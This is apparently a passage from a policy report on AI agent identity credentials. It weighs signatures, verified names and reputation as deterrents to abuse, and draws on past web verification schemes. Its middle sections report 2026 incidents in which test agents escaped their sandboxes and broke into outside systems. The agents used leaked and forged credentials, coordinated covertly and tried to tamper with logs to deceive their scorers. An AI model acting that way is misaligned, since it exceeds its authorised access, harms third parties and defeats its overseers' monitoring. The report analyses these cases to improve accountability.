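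This creates a deadlock, since marketplaces can't realistically refuse unsigned agents until many honest operators sign theirs, and those operators have little reason to sign until unsigned agents are refused. A large company such as Cloudflare or Visa could break the deadlock by favouring signed agents on many sites at once, but that would increase the power of whoever keeps the list.

The example also leaves out human visitors. Their browsers don't sign requests either, so an attacker can pretend to be a human visitor on an ordinary website.

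### What attackers do instead

The example assumes that attackers never sign. Suppose instead that half of them find a way to, while 90% of honest agents sign. The marketplace then receives 860 signed requests, of which

50 ÷ 860 ≈ 6%

are malicious. A signature is still a good sign, but a marketplace that stopped checking signed requests would let 50 attacks through. If all the attackers signed, 11% of signed requests would be malicious and every unsigned one would be honest.

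The padlock that browsers used to show next to a secure website's address meant only that the connection was encrypted and that the site controlled its address, but many people took it to mean that the site was safe. According to figures that the security company PhishLabs supplied to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, the share of phishing sites with a padlock rose from under 5% at the end of 2016 to 84% at the end of 2020. Criminals could get the certificates needed for a padlock for free, as easily as anyone else. A Web Bot Auth signature also requires little more than a web address and a key.

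An attacker can also steal a credential. The penalty for misusing it then falls on its owner, so the attacker has little to fear. Tying the credential to a private key doesn't help if the attacker controls the computer that holds the key.

Or they can *buy* an identity, either from someone willing to sell a personhood credential or from an issuer that asks few questions.

A verified name is unlikely to deter an agent's owner if their government won't extradite them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and published their names and photographs, but none of them is known to have appeared in a US court.

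Identity should deter misconduct best when people have a reputation they want to keep. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of a good reputation on eBay by having an established seller offer matching batches of old postcards, some under the seller's usual account and others under new ones. Buyers paid the established account about 8% more.

On a £400 washing machine, 8% is £32. Suppose a seller could take the money and never send the machine, saving the £320 it would have cost. Cheating once would cost the seller a good name, which is worth £32 on each later sale, so it would pay unless the seller expected at least

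£320 ÷ £32 = 10

more sales. A shop that plans to stay in business will therefore be honest even if nobody ever sues it. An agent that someone sets up for one afternoon has no such reason, and verifying its name doesn't give it one unless the penalty follows the owner.

### How long did it take to trace the labs' own agents?

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The agents did not identify themselves to the organisations, so these cases give some idea of how long it takes to trace an agent without an ID.

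OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the second week of July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and reported the case to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

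On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The companies therefore linked the attack to OpenAI by comparing evidence, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

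That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they weren't. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million records and found no more cases.

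| Incident | When it happened | When the lab made the connection | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Second week of July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Claude at three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Claude at a fourth organisation | January | August | By 9 September |

In the Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the activity. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three cases in two days and began telling the organisations three days later. The first two organisations it reached had not detected the activity, so they had no reason to look for the agent's owner.

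### Would an ID have helped?

An agent that does its assigned task through the usual channels will show its ID if its operator has set it up to do so. OpenAI's agents instead reached the internet through a flaw in a shared internal service. They weren't supposed to have internet access, so OpenAI had no reason to give them an ID for websites, and they could have left it out even if they'd had one.

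The agents also used other people's identities. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. Anyone who trusted the login records would have blamed the owners. Inside OpenAI, agents obtained a secret signing key and used it to make administrator credentials that the software accepted as genuine. A valid signature is weak evidence of identity if an agent can issue its own credentials.

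Investigators also cannot rely on records that agents can change. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined how the agents had worked together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and that their efforts to deceive the software that scored the test included trying to tamper with logs.

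An operator could instead identify its agents at the point where their traffic leaves its network. Every request would then carry the operator's name, whether or not the agent cooperated. Hugging Face's records already contained the name of an OpenAI server, which helped confirm the connection to OpenAI. If a public register had linked that name to someone at OpenAI who answered urgent reports, the companies might have found the connection a few days earlier. Identifying traffic this way would still miss some requests, because the agents also used other companies' services to send them.

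The operator's own monitoring matters far more for the organisations that hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the tests as they ran, or checking beforehand whether they could reach the internet, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Whom the ID names also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access. If the ID had named only the model's developer, a victim would have contacted Anthropic, which wasn't running the test.

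### The agents on the German wiki

Some agents have identified themselves without any formal scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that agents describing themselves as OpenAI's used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, counted around 18,000 of their posts and published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident within days.

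The agents' descriptions of themselves were useful clues, but anyone could have written them. OpenAI's confirmation was much better evidence. Volunteers then looked for similar agents elsewhere by searching for the odd names these agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group found signs of such agents on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. At that point, the volunteers hadn't traced the agents on most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

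If the posts had carried signatures from OpenAI's network, the owners of these sites could have identified the company in minutes. They would still have had to notice the posts, and the owners of an open wiki that almost nobody reads have little reason to check signatures. Muncaster quotes OpenAI as saying that AI companies lack a clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it doesn't look like an ordinary security breach. A duty to tell the affected sites would have worked without any credential, as long as OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

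### Verified company names in browsers

Web browsers have already tried showing people verified names. From about 2007, they displayed a company's legal name, often in green, beside the address of a site with an *extended validation* certificate. To get one, a company had to prove to a certificate authority that it legally existed.

Verified website names did little to protect people in a small study by Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in which 27 people judged whether 12 websites were genuine. The names didn't help them spot the two cleverest types of fake. People who had read a help page about the browser's security features were more likely to accept both real and fake sites when the browser showed no warning.

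Google later tested the names on a much larger scale. For *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the names from some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with other users'. Most measures didn't change. The researchers also tried 14 variations in how browsers display a site's name and address, and none significantly improved people's understanding of whose login page they were on. Chrome and Firefox moved the names out of the address bar later that year.

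A verified name could also be accurate but misleading. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll spent $177 to register a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and get a certificate for it. Some browsers then showed his site under the same name as the well-known payment company, which was registered in another state.

Software could do better than people here, because it can check a credential every time and refuse to continue if something is missing. But it has to compare something unique, such as a company's registration number or public key. A seller's agent that looked only for "Stripe, Inc" would have made the same mistake as a person.

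### What a paid tick meant on X

On Twitter, now X, a blue tick once meant that the company had confirmed who owned a notable account. In November 2022, Twitter began to sell the tick. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The real Eli Lilly apologised for the confusion.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 299 Americans about Twitter's verification ticks, and more than half misunderstood what a blue tick required. The researchers also compared accounts before and after blue ticks went on sale, and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies were especially likely to have gained one. A badge that anyone can buy will tend to attract people who want to look more trustworthy than they otherwise would, though this finding doesn't prove that the buyers were dishonest.

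The European Commission addressed this problem in its December 2025 decision against X, explaining that EU law doesn't require platforms to verify their users but forbids them from claiming to have done so when they haven't. An agent platform could avoid the same mistake by replacing a general "verified" label with the fact it checked, such as "owner confirmed an email address" or "company number checked on 3 December".

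### Whom do people trust, and whom would they blame?

Most Americans don't have much trust in the companies that would run most of these schemes. In a 2025 Gallup survey sponsored by Bentley University, 31% said they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The Pew Research Center also found in 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well, so a government register might not be more popular.

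People want to know when they are dealing with AI. In another Pew survey from 2025, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, and 53% weren't confident that they could. These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show whether a verified credential would make people trust an agent more.

In a 2023 survey of American voters, 73% said AI companies should be liable for harm their technology causes. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for stricter regulation, so it has an interest in this result. Respondents also didn't have to choose between blaming the company and blaming a user who had given the AI bad instructions.

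Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in self-driving cars where a person and a computer shared control, and asked people how much each was to blame. When only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both had, people blamed the computer less than the person, even though either could have prevented the crash. If people judge shopping agents the same way, Ana may get most of the blame for an order she approved without reading carefully, even if her operator's software chose the wrong product.
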